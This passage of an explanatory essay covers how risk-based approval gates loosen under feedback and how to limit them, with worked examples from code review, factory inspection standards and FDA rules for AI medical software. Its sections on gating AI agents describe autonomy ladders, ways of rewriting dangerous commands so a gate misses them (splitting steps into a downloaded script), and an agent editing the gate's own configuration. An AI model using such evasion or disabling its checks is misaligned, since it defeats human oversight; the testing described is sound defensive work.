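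Planted cases also change the behaviour they measure. If the ten-band company adds 20 faulty changes a week to its reviewers' queue, the harmful share rises from 1.5% to 4.2%, and reviewers get prompt feedback on each planted fault. As in the baggage-search experiments, reviewers should then become more alert to real faults but also raise more false alarms, so the company should also count wrongly rejected changes.

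The results can help estimate how many real faults get through. If reviewers catch 70% of planted faults and reject seven real ones a week, there were probably about ten, and the reviewers missed three. But this only works if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faults because those are easier to find, the company will estimate that fewer than one real fault a week gets through.

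The main objection to planting cases is that reviewers may learn to recognise them. In one test, 12 airport screeners found more threats in images made by the airport system than in images from a training program, which merged the threats into the bags differently and so gave them different colours. The test shows that a detection rate depends partly on how the images are made, though it doesn't show that the screeners had learned to spot fakes.

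A software company could base planted faults on its own past incidents, rewrite them to fit current code and use each one only once. It would also need a reliable way to remove any approved faults before they go live. With 200 planted faults, the typical error in a measured catch rate of 70% is about three percentage points. For a reviewer who has seen 20, it is about ten points, so the company should be cautious about ranking individual reviewers.

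### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When some reviewers are stricter than others but all receive similar cases, for example through random assignment, existing records contain some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient reviewer may have approved cases that a stricter one would have rejected.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases approved | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Approved cases that caused harm | 900 | 500 |
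| Harm rate among approved cases | 10% | 7.1% |

The lenient reviewer approved 2,000 more cases than the strict one and let through 400 more harms. If the lenient reviewer would also approve everything the strict one approves, the harm rate among these marginal cases is 400/2,000, or 20%, which is twice the lenient reviewer's average.

The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses such records to compare a model with a stricter reviewer. It starts with the lenient reviewer's 9,000 approved cases, whose outcomes are known, and has the model reject the 2,000 it rates riskiest. If fewer than 500 of the remaining 7,000 caused harm, the model did better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. The method can't test a rule that would approve cases the lenient reviewer rejected.

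Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what such comparisons require:

- Among cases with the same recorded features, which reviewer gets a case must not depend on its hidden risk.
- Reviewers must differ in how often they approve similar cases.
- The choice of reviewer must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to approve or reject.
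- Every kind of case must have some chance of approval.

Code review can easily break these conditions. Experienced reviewers often get the hardest changes, and a reviewer who suggests corrections before approving a change affects both its outcome and its chance of approval. The last condition fails if there is some kind of change that every reviewer rejects.

To calculate the harm rate of all cases, including those that every reviewer rejected, Chen and colleagues need another strong assumption. Roughly, hidden information that makes a case riskier must not also affect how much the reviewers differ on it. Under that assumption, the 20% would apply to all 10,000 cases, giving 2,000 harms. But the cases the lenient reviewer approved caused only 900, so the 1,000 rejected cases would have to cause the other 1,100. That is impossible, so the assumption must be false here. Without it, the records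 show only that between 900 and 1,900 of the 10,000 cases would cause harm.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating a rejection as a correct label when all reviewers agree on it. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues extend this to records in which only one expert judged each case, by estimating whether other experts would have agreed. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the records alone can't rule this out.

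### Charts that reveal drift

An owner who watches only the approval rate and the average harm rate can miss a large shift. For example, programmers at the ten-band company might start submitting many more very safe changes while the tuner opens bands 4 and 5.

| Band | Chance of harm | Weekly approvals before | Weekly approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 100 | 15 |
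| 3 | 0.04% | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0 | 20 |
| Total approvals | | 300 | 300 |
| Expected harms per week | | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If the company still receives 1,000 changes a week, the approval rate stays at 30% and the average harm rate stays at 0.023%. But the riskiest approved changes now have four times the chance of causing harm that the owners agreed to accept.

A chart of harm in the riskiest open band would show this if the company marks the owners' tolerance on it as a fixed line. Each point should include only cases old enough for most reports to have arrived. The chart can combine reported harms with the findings of blind second reviews, but the sample sizes above mean it will be slow to show a change.

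Rerunning the gate on a fixed set of old cases is a much faster way to answer the narrower question of whether the gate has changed. At the start, the company stores perhaps 1,000 cases, each with all the information the gate had and the verdict it gave. Each month it runs the current gate on the same cases, without acting on the results, and compares the verdicts. Because the cases haven't changed, any lasting difference must come from the gate. If the original gate approved 300 and the current one approves 400, the owners can see the loosening the same day and have experts examine the cases whose verdicts changed.

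The tuner must not train on the frozen set, or the gate may learn to repeat the old verdicts. A gate with a percentile threshold must apply today's actual cut-off score to the old cases. If it ranks them only against one another, it will approve the same share however much it has loosened. Language models and people can judge the same case differently each time, so the company should run the set twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. It can test human reviewers by mixing unmarked old cases into their ordinary queue, as long as the reviewers don't remember them.

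A frozen set can't reveal new tricks by the people who submit cases, and some live measurements are misleading too. Persona, an identity-verification company, gives the example of a model that catches 950 attacks and wrongly flags 50 legitimate users, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 95%. If the attackers then give up, the 50 false alarms remain and precision falls below 50%. On a conventional dashboard, the model would look as if it should be withdrawn, even though it had succeeded in stopping the attacks.

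The frozen set and the chart of marginal harm are therefore more useful together.

| Verdicts on old cases | Harm in the riskiest open band | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals | Higher | The gate has loosened too far |
| More approvals | About the same | The gate has become better at recognising safe cases |
| About the same | Higher | New cases are riskier than their scores suggest, as with reworded spam |
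| About the same | About the same | Any rise in the approval rate probably comes from better submissions |

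## Floors that feedback cannot move

The measurements described so far often show that a gate has loosened only months afterwards. A floor, the least strict setting the tuner may reach, limits the damage even if nobody is measuring. Only a decision from outside the loop can change the floor. Since higher scores mean more risk, a floor on strictness is often a maximum threshold.

When people reported only one harm in ten, the ten-band company's monthly clean-run rule let through an average of about 2.2 harms a week. If the owners had forbidden the tuner to open more than four bands, that average could not have exceeded 0.15, however few harms people reported.

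Advice on adaptive gates doesn't always include such a limit. AWS's *Design adaptive approval workflows without compromising safety* mentions risk assessment, but the metrics it names are the times taken to submit, review, approve and deploy a change. A company that tuned its gate on those times alone would have a queue rule with no limit on how far it could loosen approval.

### Six kinds of floor

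| Floor | Example | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum threshold | No automatic approval above a 0.12% chance of harm | Good results loosening the gate past that risk | The scores may be wrong |
| Cases that always need a person | Deleting a code repository | A good record on easy cases opening the way to dangerous ones | The gate may misclassify a dangerous case |
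| Minimum rate of inspection | A second reviewer checks 2% of approvals | The company losing sight of its false approvals | The second reviewer may miss faults |
| Fixed reference version | Every update must be nearly as good as the first release | Small losses adding up | Later gains may disappear |
| Loosening slower than tightening | At most one new band every 16 weeks, but immediate closure after harm | The gate loosening again before late reports arrive | Slow drift may continue |
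| Permissions that expire | An "always allow" rule lapses after 90 days | Forgotten permissions and outdated evidence staying in force | People may renew permissions without checking them |

The limit of one new band every 16 weeks would suit a company whose reports of harm arrive 12 weeks late, because it would have four weeks of reports about each new band before opening another. But this floor limits only how fast the threshold can loosen. If nobody reported harm, the company could still go from three bands to ten in a little over two years, so it also needs a maximum threshold.

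### One class of action at a time

Jarmak combines several of these floors in a method for giving AI agents more authority. Each class of action, such as restarting a service, has its own "autonomy ladder", and an agent moves up one rung at a time based only on its record in that class. Hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace the credentials that programs use to log in. An operator can usually fix a bad restart by restarting again, but a bad credential change may lock operators out of the systems they need for recovery.

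Irreversible and far-reaching actions stay off the ladders, so a person always has to authorise them, however good the agent's record is. In Jarmak's setup, an agent may restart services without asking but needs fresh confirmation each time before it deletes a branch or overwrites a repository's history. The design is reasonable but still needs testing, because it is based on one practitioner's article and one controlled study of how well people understood an agent's behaviour.

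The permanent floor also has a statistical justification. Some failures are so rare and serious that a company could never collect enough cases to show that the risk is acceptable. Taneja and Weber's formula requires 598 clean approvals in a row for a tolerated failure rate of 0.5%. An agent that takes an action twice a week would need nearly six years to reach that number, even with no rejections. Taneja and Weber ban automatic approval for the most dangerous kinds of action, so a company doesn't have to show that the risk of automating them is acceptable.

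This protection works only if the gate recognises the dangerous action. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways without changing their effect, and their system recognised 75% of the rewrites. It caught all 20 that wrapped one command inside another. It missed all three that split a forbidden step into ordinary-looking parts by downloading a script, making it executable and then running it. They also warn that an agent with access to the machine could edit the configuration that installs the gate.

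A policy can also set a floor that the software does not enforce. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that only a person could approve, but an audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing. Jarmak therefore recommends testing a gate by causing the failures it is supposed to handle and checking that a rejection blocks every route to the action.

### Three ways to set the number

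**From costs.** Let p be the chance that a change causes harm, H the cost of that harm and R the cost of rejecting a harmless change. Approving the change costs p × H on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R. Approval is the cheaper choice only if

p < R / (R + H).

Suppose a false rejection costs the ten-band company €60 in delay and reviewers' time, and a harmful change costs €50,000. The limit is then 60/50,060, or 0.12%, which would admit bands 1 to 4. The limit depends heavily on the estimated cost of harm. If a harmful change costs €500,000, the limit falls to 0.012%, and only band 1 qualifies.

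The formula assumes that a rejection always prevents the harm. If rejected changes go to reviewers who spend €60 on each and catch only 70% of the harmful ones, the limit rises to 60/(0.7 × 50,000), or 0.17%, and band 5 also qualifies.

Owners can set a floor from the total harm they can tolerate. Suppose that is an average of at most 20 harms a year from automatic approvals. Five open bands would cause about 16 a year and six about 33, so this limit allows five bands.

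The owners may also base a floor on the evidence, by requiring 95% confidence that the harm rate in each open band is below the 0.12% limit. After two years, the company has outcomes for 10,400 changes in each of bands 1 to 3. If the changes in those bands caused one, two and four harms respectively, which is about what the table predicts, the upper confidence limits are 0.046%, 0.061% and 0.088%, so all three bands qualify. The company has no outcomes for band 4, so it can't open that band yet.

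| Method | What the owners decide | Bands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | A false rejection costs €60 and a harm costs €50,000 | 4 |
| Total harm | At most 20 harms a year on average | 5 |
| Evidence | 95% confidence that each band is below 0.12% | 3 |

The evidence sets the limit here because it allows the fewest bands. The other two methods gave higher answers only because the example provides the true harm rate of every band, which the company doesn't know. The owners can use costs to decide how much risk to accept, but not to identify which changes are risky.

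Random release could supply the missing evidence, but slowly. Band 4's true rate of 0.08% is not far below the limit, so the company would need roughly 40,000 released changes for an 80% chance of showing that the band qualifies, which would take about 15 years at 50 a week. If it also counted near misses, and there were ten for every harm, it would need about 3,700 changes, or 17 months.

A different limit can become the strictest as the company grows. If submissions rose sixfold with the same mix of risks, three bands would cause about 22 harms a year, so the limit on total harm would allow only two bands. The limit from costs would stay the same, because it applies to each change separately.

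The tuner must not raise the maximum whenever its records seem good enough, because feedback would then move the floor. At a scheduled review, the owners should decide whether to raise the maximum, using evidence that doesn't come only from the gate's own approvals.

### How factories limit reduced inspection

Manufacturers worked out rules of this kind long before software companies needed them. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time.

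1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. From then on, inspect only a randomly chosen fraction f of the items.
3. As soon as an inspected item is defective, return to inspecting every item.

If a steady share p of the items is defective, the share that inspectors check in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

If the factory replaces every defective item it finds with a good one, it ships a defective share of p × (1 − F). The table uses a run of 100 items and a fraction of 10%.

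| Defective items produced | Items inspected | Defective items shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

On average, no more than about 1.1% of shipped items are defective, at any steady level of production quality. This is a clean-run rule, but it has two safeguards that the ten-band company's monthly rule lacks. The inspection rate never falls below 10%, and a single defect brings back full inspection.

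The guarantee depends on inspectors who miss nothing. If they overlook half of the defects, they also return to full inspection less often. If a line produces 5% defective items, about 3.5% of the items it ships would then be defective, more than three times the supposed maximum. The same weakness would affect a software gate whose reviewers approve carelessly.

Many factories inspect goods in batches, accepting or rejecting each batch based on a sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts a US military standard's rules for changing how strict these inspections are. A table compares these rules with those in the 1999 edition of the international standard ISO 2859-1.

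| Change | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | 10 batches in a row pass | A "switching score" of at least 30, steady production and agreement from the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails | One batch fails, production becomes irregular or other conditions warrant it |
| Normal to tightened | Two of five consecutive batches fail | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
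| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection | Five batches in total fail during tightened inspection |

For plans that use a single sample per batch, the switching score depends on how many defective items a passing sample may contain. If the plan allows none or one, each batch that passes adds two points. If it allows two or more, a batch adds three points, but only if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality level. Any other result resets the score to zero. To reach 30 points, a supplier therefore needs 15 scoring batches in a row under the first rule or 10 under the second.

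Suppose each batch from a good supplier has a 95% chance of passing and each batch from a poor one has an 80% chance. The good supplier has a 46% chance of passing 15 in a row, and the poor one has a 3.5% chance. Over five batches, the chance of at least two failures is about 2% for the good supplier and 26% for the poor one. The rules therefore distinguish the two fairly well, and a supplier can lose the privilege much faster than it can earn it.

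A supplier under these rules can't earn an exemption from inspection, however good its record. Reduced samples are typically about 40% as large as normal ones, so inspectors still collect evidence. The complete stop is useful too, because acceptance can't resume until the supplier has acted to improve quality. The step, clean-run and queue rules have no equivalent.

The standards assume that inspectors take random samples, know the result at once and judge batches from one fairly steady process. They also work best when the supplier loses something if a batch fails. A company that approves an AI agent's code changes can sample at random, but faults may take months to appear and a new model can change the process suddenly.

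### Planned changes to medical software

US law sets a fixed reference version for makers of AI medical software. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a plan for future changes, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* allows comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. The FDA may accept such a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes.

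The FDA published its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The December text recommends that a manufacturer compare each modified version with both the original and the last modified version. The manufacturer should also set acceptance criteria in advance, keep test data separate from training data and limit the plan to a small number of specific changes. The FDA suggests limits on how far automatic updates may go.

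The manufacturer can't relax the plan just because earlier updates went well. The FDA says a change to the plan will generally need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, for instance by releasing a version that failed the plan's criteria, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version of the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission.

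Comparing each new version with both the original and its predecessor still doesn't protect later gains. Suppose software starts with a sensitivity of 80% and improves to 90%, and the criteria allow a loss of two percentage points in each comparison. Six more updates could then lower its sensitivity to 78%, with each one passing both tests. In the simulations of medical software, comparing each proposed version with every approved version protected better against such losses.

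The predicate can also change, because once the FDA clears a new submission for the modified device, that version can serve as a predicate. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether each earlier change made under the plan was adequate, but it needs to understand how the device performs now. Bio-creep therefore remains possible over a series of submissions, but each new predicate requires an FDA decision.

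A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a good record in one use can't authorise another. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of regulators assumes the same limit in its new guidance for software. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to finish its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and to draft advice on generative AI.

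### Percentile and absolute limits

A maximum threshold can be a percentile, such as the safest 30% of this week's changes, or an absolute risk, such as a 0.04% chance of harm. At the ten-band company, both rules would at first admit bands 1 to 3, but they respond very differently when submissions change.

| Situation | Safest 30%: approvals a week | Safest 30%: harms a week | At most 0.04%: approvals a week | At most 0.04%: harms a week |
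|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 300 | 0.07 | 300 | 0.07 |
| Every change becomes four times as risky | 300 | 0.28 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Every change becomes a quarter as risky | 300 | 0.02 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 extra changes arrive, all riskier than band 10 | 600 | 0.63 | 300 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the gate rejects all the extra changes under both rules. But the extra changes double the number of submissions, so the safest 30% now also includes bands 4 to 6. Harm rises ninefold, although the newly approved changes are exactly as risky as when the gate rejected them.

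An absolute limit avoids this problem, but it needs a score that estimates the probability of harm accurately, whereas a percentile only needs a score that ranks changes correctly. An absolute limit can also send reviewers more cases when changes become riskier. If every change became four times as risky, they would receive 900 changes a week instead of 700.

A company without reliable probabilities can set its threshold at a percentile of the scores from one reference month, then keep that score fixed so that later submissions can't move it. A company worried about the number of automatic approvals could add a weekly cap, which would have limited the increase when submissions became safer.

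### How floors wear away

A tuner that keeps loosening after clean months will spend much of its time at the maximum. Suppose the ten-band company uses its monthly rule but never opens more than four bands. The gate is then at the maximum in about 56% of months if people report every harm, and in about 94% if they report one in ten. The owners should therefore choose a maximum they would accept as the everyday setting rather than an emergency limit.

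Exceptions can do more harm than everything the floor allows. When automatic approval is limited to four bands, it causes 0.15 harms a week. If the company makes exceptions for one in twenty of the changes in bands 5 to 10, those 30 changes add about 0.5 harms a week. Each exception may have a good reason, but the owners should count them all against the same limit on total harm. Expiry dates also help by keeping exceptions from accumulating. If teams obtain ten exceptions a month and each lasts 90 days, about 30 are in force at any time. Without expiry dates, there would be 240 after two years.

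Retraining the scoring model can loosen an absolute limit even if the number stays the same. Suppose the company's first model estimates risks correctly, but its successor learns from records that include only one in ten harms, so its estimates are a tenth of the true risks. Band 7, where 0.64% of changes cause harm, gets an estimate of 0.064% and passes the unchanged 0.12% limit. The gate now approves seven bands instead of four and lets through 1.27 harms a week.

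The company can catch this by running both models on its frozen set of old cases before switching. Jarmak similarly warns that a record collected with one combination of model, prompts and surrounding software describes only that combination, and that changing any part reopens the question.

### When a floor is too strict

Floors also preserve their owners' mistakes. If the ten-band company keeps band 4 closed for lack of evidence, reviewing its 100 weekly changes costs about €6,000. Approving them would cause an average of 0.08 harms and €4,000 in costs a week. The floor keeps the company in the strictness trap, wasting about €2,000 a week even if the reviewers catch every fault.

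A floor based on classes of case can stay wrong about individual cases indefinitely. In Taneja and Weber's trial, the gate classified the creation of a new file as a destructive command because the text going into the file contained a dangerous-looking pattern. Destructive commands can never earn automatic approval, so the error would persist through any number of harmless repetitions until someone fixed the classification.

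An old floor can also be too permissive. If a company requires a person to review everything in its payments folder, and programmers later move the payment code elsewhere, the rule no longer covers that code. A fixed reference version can become a poor standard too. If hospitals buy new scanners and the original software reads the new images badly, an update that reads them equally badly will pass a comparison with the original. An absolute minimum for accuracy would prevent this.

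For these reasons, owners should review floors on fixed dates and be able to loosen them when independent evidence supports it. The argument for waiting is weaker when harm is visible, quick to appear and easy to undo. If band 4's true rate were 0.5%, the ten-band company would lose about €19,000 a week by opening it, but would see a harm every two weeks on average and could soon close the band again. If the same faults took a year to appear, the company could lose nearly €1 million before it saw the first one.
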